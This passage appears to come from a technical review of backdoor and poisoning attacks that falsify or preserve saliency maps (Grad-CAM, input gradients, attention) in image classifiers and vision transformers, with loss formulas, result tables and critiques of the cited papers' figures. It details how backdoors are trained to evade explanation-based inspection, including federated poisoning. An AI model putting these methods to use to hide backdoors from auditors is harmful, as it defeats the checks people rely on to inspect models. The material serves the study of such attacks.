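Fang and Choromanska start from a finished classifier with weights $\theta_0$. They copy some of the training pictures, add the trigger $T$ to the copies and keep the correct labels. Training then continues with a different loss for each group:

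$$\text{clean:}\quad \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{triggered:}\quad \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_\theta(x \oplus T),\, r^t\big)$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is in both lines, so it protects predictions with and without the trigger. The term with weight $\alpha$ protects the clean maps by penalising any difference from the original network's map for the same picture. Without this term, the network could learn to show the false map on every picture.

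The target $r^t$ is a bright frame around the edge of the picture, as in the location attack of Heo and colleagues. Fang and Choromanska also try an untargeted version, which resembles the top-k attack. The untargeted version replaces the last term with the sum of the squared scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map.

Noppel and colleagues use one weighted loss for all pictures. The desired map is the original network's map for a clean picture and the attacker's map for a triggered one. Half of the training pictures carry the trigger. The weight on the map distance, $\lambda$, is between 0.85 and 0.95 in the single-trigger attacks.

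### Birds and chest X-rays

Fang and Choromanska attacked two networks that recognise 200 bird species and one that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The next table gives their results for birds, in percent. Accuracy is top-1, and the triggered photographs are those with the "nashville" filter.

| Network | Method under attack | Goal | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
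| VGG19 | None (baseline) | – | 80.6 | 76.1 | – |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | Frame | 79.9 | 73.7 | 99.5 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 79.2 | 74.5 | 98.1 |
| VGG19 | Input gradients | Frame | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| VGG19 | Input gradients | Untargeted | 76.4 | 74.3 | 59.6 |
| VGG19 | VisualBackProp | Frame | 74.4 | 67.7 | 99.7 |
| VGG19 | VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 78.0 | 72.4 | 96.4 |
| ResNet50 | None (baseline) | – | 81.7 | 78.6 | – |
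| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | Frame | 82.3 | 77.2 | 99.8 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 82.1 | 77.6 | 99.7 |
| ResNet50 | Input gradients | Frame | 77.7 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| ResNet50 | Input gradients | Untargeted | 77.1 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| ResNet50 | VisualBackProp | Frame | 81.4 | 78.1 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50 | VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 81.6 | 80.0 | 77.3 |

The effect on clean accuracy depends heavily on the explanation method and the network. Attacking input gradients on VGG19 with the frame target lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Attacking Grad-CAM on ResNet50 with the same target raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and succeeded on nearly every picture. The gain probably comes from the additional training rather than from the false maps.

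Attacks that reduce clean accuracy more do not succeed more often. On ResNet50, the attacks on input gradients lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 and 4.6 points and succeeded on fewer than half of the maps. The thresholds for success differ from row to row, but the gap between success rates of 44% and nearly 100% is too large for the thresholds alone to explain.

VGG19 lost more clean accuracy than ResNet50 in five of the six comparisons. The gap was largest for VisualBackProp with the frame target, where VGG19 lost 6.2 points and ResNet50 lost 0.3. Fang and Choromanska do not explain the difference.

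The attacked networks mostly still produced ordinary maps for clean photographs. The correct rate, the share of clean maps that do not count as fooled, ranged from 90.7% to 99.8%. It was lowest for the attacks on input gradients in ResNet50, where the trigger separated ordinary from false maps rather poorly. In those attacks, 9.3% of the clean maps met the criterion for a false map, compared with only 43.5% of the triggered maps with the frame target.

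For the X-rays, the trigger is a faint moiré pattern, and average AUROC takes the place of accuracy:

| Method under attack | Goal | Clean AUROC | Triggered AUROC | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0.837 | 0.818 | – |
| Grad-CAM | Frame | 0.837 | 0.820 | 83.7 |
| Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 0.828 | 0.809 | 88.0 |
| Input gradients | Frame | 0.822 | 0.810 | 75.0 |
| Input gradients | Untargeted | 0.831 | 0.813 | 63.1 |
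| VisualBackProp | Frame | 0.836 | 0.825 | 94.0 |
| VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 0.836 | 0.825 | 99.2 |

Three of the six attacks lowered clean AUROC by at most 0.001, and the largest drop was 0.015. Three attacked networks also ranked the triggered X-rays better than the unattacked network did. Only the attacked networks were trained on images with moiré stripes, so the unattacked network is an imperfect baseline for triggered images.

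### Separating the trigger from the false map

A fairer baseline would be a network trained on triggered pictures without learning any false maps. Another of Fang and Choromanska's experiments comes close to this, although they designed it for a different purpose. They swapped the two losses so that the network gives a true map when the trigger is present and a false one when it is absent. The trigger is meant to work as a key, so that only selected users can see the true explanations.

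For each kind of picture, one can therefore compare networks that learned to give it a false map with networks that learned to give it a true one. These are the average top-1 accuracies, in percent, over the twelve combinations of network, method and goal for the birds:

| | Networks that give a false map | Networks that give a true map |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs without the filter | 77.0 | 78.6 |
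| Photographs with the filter | 74.7 | 77.7 |

On filtered photographs, the networks with false maps were less accurate in all twelve combinations, by 3.0 points on average. On unfiltered photographs they were less accurate in eight, and the four exceptions were the attacks on input gradients. Fang and Choromanska chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for the two versions, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that giving a false map lowers accuracy on the pictures that get it, beyond any accuracy lost because the trigger covers or recolours the picture.

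It also changes how to interpret the main results. With Grad-CAM and the frame target, VGG19 reached 73.7% on filtered photographs, 2.4 points below the unattacked network. The version with the swapped losses, which also trained on filtered photographs but gave true maps for them, reached 78.3%. Measured against that version, the false maps lowered performance by 4.6 points.

### One trigger and four triggers on CIFAR-10

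Noppel and colleagues attacked a ResNet20 with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. Their trigger is a white square with a black border, and the target map is also a square. The figures below are from Noppel's thesis, which slightly revises those in the 2022 paper. The experiments cover input gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the hybrid that weights activation maps by relevance. Each attack used one of two measures of map distance in training, mean squared error or structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), and the table reports the distance in the same measure.

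| Training distance | Method under attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean map to original map | Triggered accuracy (%) | Triggered map to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Input gradients | 91.7 | 0.603 | 81.6 | 0.120 |
| MSE | Grad-CAM | 91.6 | 0.097 | 89.3 | 0.043 |
| MSE | Relevance-CAM | 91.3 | 0.114 | 88.8 | 0.057 |
| DSSIM | Input gradients | 91.8 | 0.248 | 87.0 | 0.086 |
| DSSIM | Grad-CAM | 91.7 | 0.063 | 88.4 | 0.055 |
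| DSSIM | Relevance-CAM | 91.0 | 0.105 | 89.0 | 0.035 |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Accuracy on triggered pictures was 2.6 to 10.3 points below the clean baseline, and the largest drop was with input gradients.

The thesis also makes the errors easier to interpret. It subtracts the mean from each map and divides by the standard deviation, so two unrelated maps have a mean squared error of about 2 instead of something below 1. On this scale, a clean Grad-CAM map with an error of 0.097 closely resembles the original. The figure of 0.603 for input gradients is a considerable change, although clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. (The scale is less exact for input gradients, because the thesis normalises each colour channel before it picks the largest value.)

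Noppel and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the learning rate by grid search on the same 10,000 images they used for evaluation, so their results may be slightly better than they would be on new images.

One network can also hold several triggers. In another experiment, a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross each produce a map of the same shape. The ranges in the table cover the four triggers:

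| Training distance | Method under attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Triggered map to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Input gradients | 91.2 | 84.6–86.4 | 0.183–0.245 |
| MSE | Grad-CAM | 91.6 | 86.1–86.9 | 0.037–0.131 |
| MSE | Relevance-CAM | 91.4 | 88.0–88.3 | 0.071–0.171 |
| DSSIM | Input gradients | 91.9 | 90.7–91.2 | 0.486–0.504 |
| DSSIM | Grad-CAM | 91.5 | 87.5–88.8 | 0.048–0.150 |
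| DSSIM | Relevance-CAM | 91.3 | 87.1–87.6 | 0.039–0.134 |

Using four triggers instead of one caused little or no further loss of clean accuracy. The largest was half a point, in the attack on input gradients with mean squared error. In the attack on Grad-CAM, also with mean squared error, accuracy on triggered pictures was 2 to 3 points lower with four triggers than with one.

The attack with several triggers in Noppel's thesis failed to reproduce the target explanations when training used DSSIM on input gradients, although the thesis describes the attack as working almost flawlessly on visual inspection. The DSSIM distance to the target was about 0.5, which corresponds to a structural similarity of zero, so these maps had practically nothing in common with the targets. This setting also had by far the highest accuracy on triggered pictures.

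### Why triggered pictures lose accuracy

That failed attack is a useful control because the network had trained on pictures with the same four triggers and still classified about 91% of them correctly. The triggers alone can therefore account for a loss of about one point, so most of the loss in the successful attacks must come from learning the false maps.

This is probably because the two parts of the loss agree on clean pictures and conflict on triggered ones. Before the attack, the network already gives the right label and the desired map for nearly every clean picture, and it only has to keep doing so. On triggered pictures, it has to produce the same map whatever the picture shows while still giving different labels to different pictures.

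For Grad-CAM on a ResNet, the conflict follows from the arithmetic. The last step of such a network averages each activation map over its grid and adds up the averages with learned weights $v_{k,c}$:

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L}\sum_k v_{k,c}\, a_{k,i}$$

Here $b_c$ is a constant for class $c$. If Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the raw score $z_c$, its weight for activation map $k$ is $v_{k,c}/|L|$. The value it gives to grid cell $i$ is then exactly what that cell contributes to the score. To make the map show a square, the network has to collect the evidence for each picture's class, such as "dog" or "ship", in the cells under the square, even when the object is elsewhere. This is possible because each cell can respond to distant parts of such a small picture, but the network has to move the information there without losing any of it.

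Noppel observed that during training, the false Grad-CAM map appears first in the quarter of the image that contains the trigger, then spreads to the rest, reaching the opposite quarter last.

### Changing the prediction as well

An attacker who wants a wrong prediction could install a prediction-preserving backdoor and use it to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Noppel and colleagues tried this on pictures of dogs, trying to make the network label them "cat". The perturbation alone succeeded on 70.3% of the pictures. Pasting the trigger on top lowered the rate to 65.7%, because it overwrote part of the perturbation. Adding the trigger first and computing the perturbation around it gave a rate of 68.3%.

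Training both effects into the backdoor is simpler. The attacker relabels the triggered copies with one target class, here "automobile", and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. The next table covers three dual attacks and one explanation-preserving attack, all trained with mean squared error. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in percent, then the distance between the map produced with the trigger present and the map the attacker wanted.

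| Desired map on triggered pictures | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 91.7 / 100.0 / 0.031 | 91.7 / 100.0 / 0.029 | 91.7 / 100.0 / 0.029 |
| Fixed random pattern | 91.7 / 100.0 / 0.091 | 91.6 / 100.0 / 0.000 | 91.5 / 100.0 / 0.000 |
| Inverted original map | 91.6 / 100.0 / 1.042 | 91.0 / 99.7 / 1.149 | 91.0 / 99.6 / 1.164 |
| Original map (explanation-preserving) | 91.6 / 100.0 / 0.612 | 91.3 / 99.9 / 0.113 | 90.9 / 99.8 / 0.121 |

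With DSSIM, clean accuracy was between 91.1% and 92.1%, and the success rate was between 99.4% and 100%. Across all 24 attacks, the largest loss of clean accuracy was therefore one percentage point.

A dual attack with a fixed map is easier than a prediction-preserving attack, although it changes the label as well as the map. Every triggered picture gets the same label and map, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture once it detects the trigger. For input gradients, the distance to the square was 0.031 in the dual attack and 0.120 in the prediction-preserving attack. The prediction-preserving attack seems to be harder because it must keep many different predictions correct.

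The error of 0.029 for the square is probably the lowest Grad-CAM can reach. Grad-CAM enlarges an 8×8 grid to make its map, which blurs the edges, so the map cannot match a sharp square. The random pattern is itself an enlarged 8×8 grid, and its error was 0.000. A plain square would arouse suspicion, whereas Noppel intends the random pattern to look like a malfunction, so that an analyst sets the picture aside instead of investigating it.

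Maps that depend on the picture are harder to produce. To show the inverted or the original map, the network must retain information about the map it would have produced without the trigger while it predicts "automobile". Clean accuracy still fell by at most 1.0 point.

The errors above 1 for inverted maps may not mean that the attack failed for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. The attack computes its target by multiplying the original map by −1 and adding 1. If the original has a mean of 0, the target has a mean of 1, and no map with a mean of 0 can then have an error below 1. This would explain why the inverted maps look right for these two methods despite the high errors. For input gradients, Noppel reports that the maps did not reliably reach the target, and the DSSIM of 0.498 in the corresponding attack supports this.

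The explanation-preserving attack is the most useful for hiding a backdoor. In Noppel's examples, all three explanation methods clearly highlighted the trigger in an ordinary backdoored network, but under the explanation-preserving attack they highlighted the same parts of the picture as before. Noppel judges that even the input-gradient maps look very similar to the originals, although their average error of 0.612 is the largest of the three.

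### Why input gradients are the hardest to control

Attacks on input gradients were the least reliable in both sets of experiments. Noppel attributes this to the maps being made up of isolated bright dots. It is difficult to make such a map highlight a large connected area. With ResNet20, an input-gradient map has 1,024 values to adjust, while a Grad-CAM map of the same picture has only 64, and stretching these fills the area automatically.

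The number of values in the maps cannot fully explain why attacks on input gradients had low fooling rates. Fang and Choromanska also found high-resolution maps difficult to train on, so they averaged the input-gradient maps over blocks of pixels during training. This reduced a 224×224-pixel map to a grid of 7×7 or 14×14 cells, about as coarse as Grad-CAM. The attacks on input gradients still had the lowest fooling rates on all three networks.

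A better explanation may be that Grad-CAM depends on activations inside the network, which an attacker can rearrange without changing the outputs. But to change an input gradient, the attacker has to change the outputs for pictures close to the triggered one. If the network must still recognise a dog, its output has to depend on the dog's pixels, and that dependence tends to show up in the gradient. In the dual attack, the output no longer has to depend on the dog, and the input-gradient maps came much closer to the square.

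Fang and Choromanska also gave the classification loss a lower weight when they attacked input gradients than when they attacked the other two methods, for every network and both goals. On ResNet50 with the frame target, $\beta$ was 0.01 for input gradients, 0.2 for Grad-CAM and 0.5 for VisualBackProp. A low weight lets training sacrifice accuracy to change the map. They presumably needed it to change the maps at all, but a higher weight might have given smaller accuracy losses and even lower fooling rates. Their results show one point on each trade-off curve, and the points for input gradients are closer to the end that favours changing the map.

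### Traffic signs and repeated runs

Noppel's thesis adds a second dataset, German traffic signs in 43 classes, with pictures of 40×40 pixels. The unattacked network classifies 98.4% of the 12,630 test pictures correctly. Each range covers three explanation methods and two distance measures, in percent:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving, square | 97.6–98.5 | 96.1–98.1 | – |
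| Dual, square | 95.9–97.7 | – | 99.9–100.0 |
| Explanation-preserving | 96.6–97.8 | – | 100.0 |

The prediction-preserving attacks reduced accuracy on triggered pictures by at most 2.3 points, less than they did on CIFAR-10. The attack using DSSIM on input gradients also repeated the earlier pattern. Its map missed the target completely (a distance of 0.497), and the network had its highest accuracy on triggered signs.

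The other two attacks reduced clean accuracy more than they did on CIFAR-10. The largest drop was from 98.4% to 95.9%, in a dual attack on Grad-CAM. That 2.5-point drop adds about 316 mistakes to the about 200 that the unattacked network makes on the test set. Noppel calls the results comparable to those on CIFAR-10, which is true of the success rates but not of the accuracy lost.

All the CIFAR-10 attacks above started from the same pretrained network, so they do not show how much success depends on luck. Noppel later repeated some of them on three networks trained from scratch. The dual attack on Grad-CAM with the square target succeeded on almost every picture in all three runs. The same attack on input gradients had an average success rate of 89.6% with a standard deviation of 15 points, despite a search over 100 settings per network instead of 10. Two runs near 100% and one near 70%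 would give these figures. Attacks also failed to make input gradients show a small bright patch in the corner opposite the trigger. An attacker who controls training can discard a bad run and try again, so this unreliability mainly adds computing time.

### Keeping a vision transformer's attention in place

All the networks so far are convolutional. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor for vision transformers that uses a trigger too faint to see and is also stealthy in its effect on attention, the weights that determine how much each tile of the picture draws on every other tile. People often display these weights as a map and read it as an explanation. Other backdoors designed for vision transformers tend to pull attention towards the trigger, which reveals them.

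PASTA counters this with a term in the loss that measures how far the trigger moves the attention map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}} = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{x \in D_T} \big\| A_\theta(x \oplus T) - A_\theta(x) \big\|_2$$

where $A_\theta$ is the attention map of the current network and $D_T$ is the set of pictures chosen to receive the trigger. The attack is therefore similar in aim to an explanation-preserving one. The prediction changes to the attacker's class, and the attention map should stay as it was. Unlike the clean-map term of Fang and Choromanska, this term compares two maps from the same network. It does not stop the attention on clean pictures from drifting away from that of the original network.

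The attacker controls the whole training process and optimises the trigger along with the weights. Training alternates between a few steps on the trigger and a few on the network, so that each can adapt to small changes in the other. The trigger fills one 16×16-pixel tile, and the attacker can later place it on any tile.

Making the trigger fainter makes these backdoors less effective. Liu and colleagues first trained ImageNet transformers with an ordinary trigger in the central tile and tested it on all 196 tiles. The average success rate rose from 67.0% for the faintest trigger to 98.9% for one eight times as strong. Training with a faint trigger in either of two positions instead of one raised the rate by about 10 points on average, unless both positions were corners. PASTA uses nine positions.

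| Dataset | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Average success over all tiles (%) | Change in attention, PASTA | Smallest change among rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 96.80 | 96.00 | 98.87 | 0.11 | 2.04 |
| ImageNet | 77.34 | 73.38 | 97.70 | 0.37 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.07 | 97.59 | 99.97 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.65 | 90.95 | 99.99 | 1.32 | 1.51 |

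Accuracy fell by less than one point on three datasets and by 3.96 points on the full ImageNet. Liu and colleagues give the largest drop as 2.96 points in their text, which does not match their table. Three rival attacks without an attention term scored slightly above the baseline on ImageNet. This could mean that hiding the shift in attention reduces accuracy on a hard task, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

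The evidence that PASTA keeps attention stealthy is strong on ImageNet and weaker on the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, a conventional visible patch moved attention less than PASTA did, although the patch lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. In all these measurements, the trigger was in the top left tile, far from most objects. PASTA's trigger is so faint that it might have attracted little attention even without the additional loss term. The loss constrains only attention, so Grad-CAM or input gradients might still highlight the tile with the trigger.

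## Attacks through part of the training data

An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot add a saliency-map penalty to the loss, because someone else runs the training. Researchers have mostly studied how such poisoning affects predictions. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) distinguishes label flipping, which makes a model worse in general, from backdoor poisoning, which can leave accuracy on clean data high. Saliency maps are harder to control by poisoning, because a label specifies which answer the network should give but not which pixels it should use.

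Poisoning also makes it harder to measure how much an attack degrades the model. If the victim trains from scratch on poisoned data, there is no earlier version of the model to compare against. The nearest substitute is a clean network, trained without the planted pictures. But even two clean networks differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. A fair test therefore has to show that the poisoned network differs from a clean one by more than two clean networks differ from each other.

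### Steering the map of one chosen picture

An early attack of this kind aims at a single test picture $T$ that the attacker knows in advance. Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, make poisoned pictures $P$ by slightly altering $T$ itself or training pictures of the same class. They look for the alterations that solve

$$\min_P\; \|h_{\hat\theta}(T) - r^t\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|P - T\|^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(T, c;\, \hat\theta)$$

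where $r^t$ is the desired map, $c$ is the class of $T$, and $\hat\theta$ are the weights that the victim will get by training on the clean and poisoned pictures together. The second term keeps the poisoned pictures close to $T$, so that they strongly influence how the network treats it. The third keeps the prediction for $T$ unchanged.

$\hat\theta$ depends on $P$, but retraining a network after every small alteration would take far too long, so the attack repeats three steps instead. It works out how the weights would have to move to bring the map of $T$ closer to the target, alters the poisoned pictures so that ordinary training would tend to move the weights that way, and then takes one ordinary training step. Because the attacker cannot know the victim's random choices, the attack does this on several networks with different starting weights and averages the alterations.

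On Stanford Dogs, which has 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds, Zhang, Gao and Su chose ten target pictures and compared the regions highlighted by the manipulated and desired maps. The number of pixels in both regions, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.31 for class activation mapping and 0.22 for input gradients. If the two regions were equally large, the manipulated maps covered 47% of the desired region for class activation mapping and 36% for input gradients. A simpler attack, which blends the target picture with training pictures that already have suitable maps, reached only 0.07 and 0.05 on the same measure.

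The attacker needs to control only part of the training data, but the requirements are still considerable. The attack typically needed less than 10% of the training set, but 10% would be about 1,850 photographs, and the collection has only about 170 of each breed. The attacker also has to know the network's architecture and weights. The attack is meant to preserve classification performance, but the paper reports no accuracy figures.

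Poisoning is better suited to attacking LIME, because LIME relies on partly covered copies of an image, and an attacker can plant such copies in the training data with whatever labels would produce the desired explanation. Noppel reports that the Makrut attack on LIME also works through poisoned data alone.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without pooling their data. A group of hospitals might do this with scans that they are not allowed to share. A central server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a set of participants, called clients. Each client $i$ trains the model for a while on its own $n_i$ pictures and returns new weights $w_t^i$. The server then averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data:

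$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\, w_t^i$$

Training takes dozens of these rounds. If one of ten equally large clients is hostile, it contributes a tenth of the average, but it can push the model in the same direction every round. The server never sees the pictures, so a hostile client doesn't have to make them look normal.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) use this setting for an attack in which hostile clients change only the colours of their pictures and keep the correct labels. For each picture, the client computes the Grad-CAM map under the current shared model and tries a grid of colour changes: rotating the hue, multiplying the red, green or blue values by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and altering brightness and contrast. It discards changes that alter the prediction and keeps the remaining one whose map has the lowest structural similarity to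 the original. It then trains on the recoloured pictures in the usual way.

The attack is based on the idea that Grad-CAM relies on an object's colours standing out from the background, so reducing that contrast should move the map. The search keeps whichever recolouring changes the map most, without measuring contrast. The attacker cannot choose what the new map looks like.

On an unpoisoned MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the maps of the recoloured pictures had an average similarity of between 0.43 and 0.50 to those of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the full search, which combined the operations, succeeded on all pictures, while changing only the hue succeeded on 60% and changing only the brightness and contrast succeeded on 52%.

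A hostile client runs its own training software, so it could also add a penalty on the maps to its local loss. Riya and colleagues deliberately assume a weaker attacker who changes only the data, so their results may understate what such a client could do.

### How far the maps moved

The next table compares Grad-CAM maps from the clean and poisoned models to show whether the shared model gives different maps for clean pictures after training. Each cell gives the structural similarity, then the peak overlap, which is the percentage of the most important pixels that the two maps share. Animals-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal, and the Fire dataset contains outdoor pictures with and without fire.

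| Dataset | Round | 10% hostile clients | 30% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.745 / 72.4 | 0.611 / 58.1 | 0.552 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.630 / 66.3 | 0.389 / 41.2 | 0.317 / 35.5 |
| Animals-10 | 20 | 0.762 / 73.5 | 0.628 / 59.7 | 0.579 / 52.3 |
| Animals-10 | 50 | 0.633 / 69.8 | 0.423 / 47.5 | 0.350 / 39.6 |
| Fire | 20 | 0.812 / 78.0 | 0.693 / 64.1 | 0.610 / 56.2 |
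| Fire | 50 | 0.651 / 70.9 | 0.429 / 49.8 | 0.351 / 41.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.693 / 68.9 | 0.541 / 52.7 | 0.463 / 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.582 / 61.2 | 0.403 / 41.4 | 0.408 / 40.7 |

According to the abstract, overlap fell by up to 35%. This seems to be a mistake, since 35.5% is the overlap that remained in the worst case, and the reduction was 64.5 points.

Riya and colleagues suggest that the loss of interpretability becomes significant when similarity drops below 0.4 and overlap below about 50%. No dataset reached these levels with 10% hostile clients, only CIFAR-10 did with 30%, at round 50, and three of the four did with 50%. By this standard, the attack needs roughly a third to a half of all clients, which is hard to reconcile with the "small fraction" in the paper's description of the attacker.

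Even these figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the tables do not show how much two training runs without hostile clients differ. The rows without hostile clients have a similarity of exactly 1.000 with no spread and an overlap of 100%, so they must compare a model with itself.

Other research shows that explanations can differ considerably even between models that have not been attacked. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), three skin-lesion models with identical AUROC gave visibly different Grad-CAM maps, with an average variation in structural similarity of 20%. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between two independently trained copies of one architecture with every explanation method it used. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared the Grad-CAM maps of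 separately trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. In its two comparisons, structural similarity was 0.87 and 0.73, but the overlap between the sets of most important pixels implies that they shared only about 20% and 13% of their members. Both shares are lower than in the most heavily poisoned model of Riya and colleagues.

These numbers are not a proper baseline for the federated experiments, because the sets of top pixels may differ in size and the federated models all start from the same pretrained weights, which should make honest runs more alike. A similarity of 0.75 after 20 rounds with 10% hostile clients could still mostly reflect variation between honest runs, but a similarity of 0.32 probably doesn't.

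The table's results fit this suspicion but do not prove it. On CIFAR-10 at round 50, making the first 10% of clients hostile lowered the overlap by 33.7 points, the next 20% by a further 25.1 and another 20% by only 5.7. Perhaps a few hostile clients cause most of the loss, or perhaps part of the first drop would have occurred without them. Either way, raising the hostile share from 10% to 50% did not even double the loss, so the drift is not roughly proportional to that share, contrary to the description by Riya and colleagues.

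A second missing control is to have the clients train on randomly recoloured pictures and see whether the maps move less than they do under the attack. Developers routinely vary the colours of training pictures to make classifiers more robust, and this may also move the maps. Riya and colleagues test random colour changes only on pictures given to a finished classifier, which is less informative.

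### What happened to accuracy

Riya and colleagues say in their abstract that they preserved a classification accuracy above 96% on every dataset. This can't be accuracy in the usual sense, because after 50 rounds without any attack, the shared model classified 70.2% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, 90.3% on Animals-10, 92.1% on Fire and 61.8% on CIFAR-100. After 20 rounds, it classified 64.7% correctly on CIFAR-10.

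For the attacked models, the main results give "prediction fidelity", which the caption defines as agreement with the unattacked model's predictions. It ranges from 92.1% to 98.7% and is below 96% in 15 of the 24 attacked settings. The tables do not include the attacked models' accuracy.

Agreement does at least limit how much accuracy can have changed. If two models give the same answer on a share $a$ of the test pictures, only the remaining pictures can make a difference, so

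$$\big|\mathrm{acc}(F_\theta) - \mathrm{acc}(F_{\tilde\theta})\big| \le 1 - a$$

On CIFAR-10 at round 50 with half the clients hostile, agreement was 98.6%, so the attacked model's accuracy must be within 1.4 points of 70.2%. On CIFAR-100 at round 20 with 30% hostile clients, agreement was 92.1%, so accuracy could have fallen by up to 7.9 points from 61.3%.

This reasoning depends on the caption's description of fidelity. The paper's text instead describes fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same when the test pictures are recoloured. Fidelity in that sense would put no bound on how much poisoning changed clean accuracy.

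The attack probably changed accuracy little, though the experiments do not establish this directly. One would expect this, because the attack uses correctly labelled pictures with altered colours. The best evidence is that fidelity was also below 100% without hostile clients, between 92.5% and 98.8%, which Riya and colleagues attribute to the random selection of clients. Hostile clients lowered fidelity by at most 3.5 points, and in several settings it rose slightly.

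### Averaging rules that resist hostile clients

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging, and the median keeps only the middle value. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small trusted dataset and gives more influence to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

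| Rule | Peak overlap (%) | Structural similarity | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 41.3 | 0.551 | 98.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 58.2 | 0.667 | 97.9 |
| Median | 59.0 | 0.671 | 97.7 |
| FLTrust | 57.7 | 0.659 | 98.5 |

Each of the three rules raised the overlap by 16 to 18 points, but none restored the original maps. Riya and colleagues explain that the poisoned updates look harmless because they preserve accuracy and have gradients of ordinary size. Under these rules, the attack needed more rounds and more hostile clients to push similarity below 0.5.

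Every value in the accuracy column is higher than any unattacked model achieved, which is also the problem with the abstract. The first row is also hard to match to an experiment. Its overlap of 41.3% matches the Fire dataset at round 50 with half the clients hostile, but the similarity there was 0.351, not 0.551. If 0.551 is a misprint for 0.351, the rules helped considerably more than the table shows.

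### Poisoning the prediction and perturbing the map

Steering explanation maps through training data is difficult, so an attacker can use the data only to control the prediction. Noppel calls this a composite attack. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor through poisoned images, then alters each triggered image to get the desired map.

Noppel copied a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, about 500, pasted a white-square trigger into each copy and labelled them all with the target class. A ResNet20 then trained from scratch on the enlarged dataset with the usual loss. When the attacker later uses the backdoor on a picture $x$, the classifier receives

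$$\tilde x = (x \oplus T) + \delta$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is zero on the trigger's pixels and at most 8/255 per colour value elsewhere. The attacker computes it in 500 steps, working only on the map for the first 100.

Attackers who control training build backdoors that fix both the prediction and the rule for the false map in advance. Here the attacker fixes only the prediction in advance and can choose a suitable map for each picture later. If a filter destroys the perturbation $\delta$, the trigger may still cause the chosen prediction. However, the attacker needs the finished model's weights to compute $\delta$.

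The next table gives the attack success rate in percent, followed by the mean squared error between the map and the attacker's target, averaged over three networks. The "other picture" target is an honest network's map for a different picture, chosen at random. The second-to-last column shows a backdoor planted by an attacker who controls training, and the last column shows ADV², which uses a perturbation without a backdoor.

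| Method and target map | Trigger only | Composite | Control of training | ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, square | 99.6 / 0.291 | 100.0 / 0.112 | 89.6 / 0.182 | 67.8 / 0.174 |
| Input gradients, opposite corner | 99.6 / 0.026 | 100.0 / 0.010 | 99.8 / 0.017 | 63.6 / 0.008 |
| Input gradients, honest map | 99.6 / 0.028 | 100.0 / 0.006 | 99.9 / 0.023 | 48.5 / 0.015 |
| Input gradients, other picture | 99.6 / 0.026 | 100.0 / 0.007 | – | 54.4 / 0.016 |
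| Grad-CAM, square | 99.6 / 0.283 | 100.0 / 0.073 | 100.0 / 0.047 | 95.3 / 0.079 |
| Grad-CAM, opposite corner | 99.6 / 0.148 | 100.0 / 0.025 | 100.0 / 0.004 | 99.8 / 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM, honest map | 99.6 / 0.124 | 100.0 / 0.001 | 100.0 / 0.015 | 31.0 / 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM, other picture | 99.6 / 0.127 | 100.0 / 0.001 | – | 53.3 / 0.011 |

These success rates include pictures that already belong to the target class, which makes little difference to the composite attack but slightly flatters ADV².

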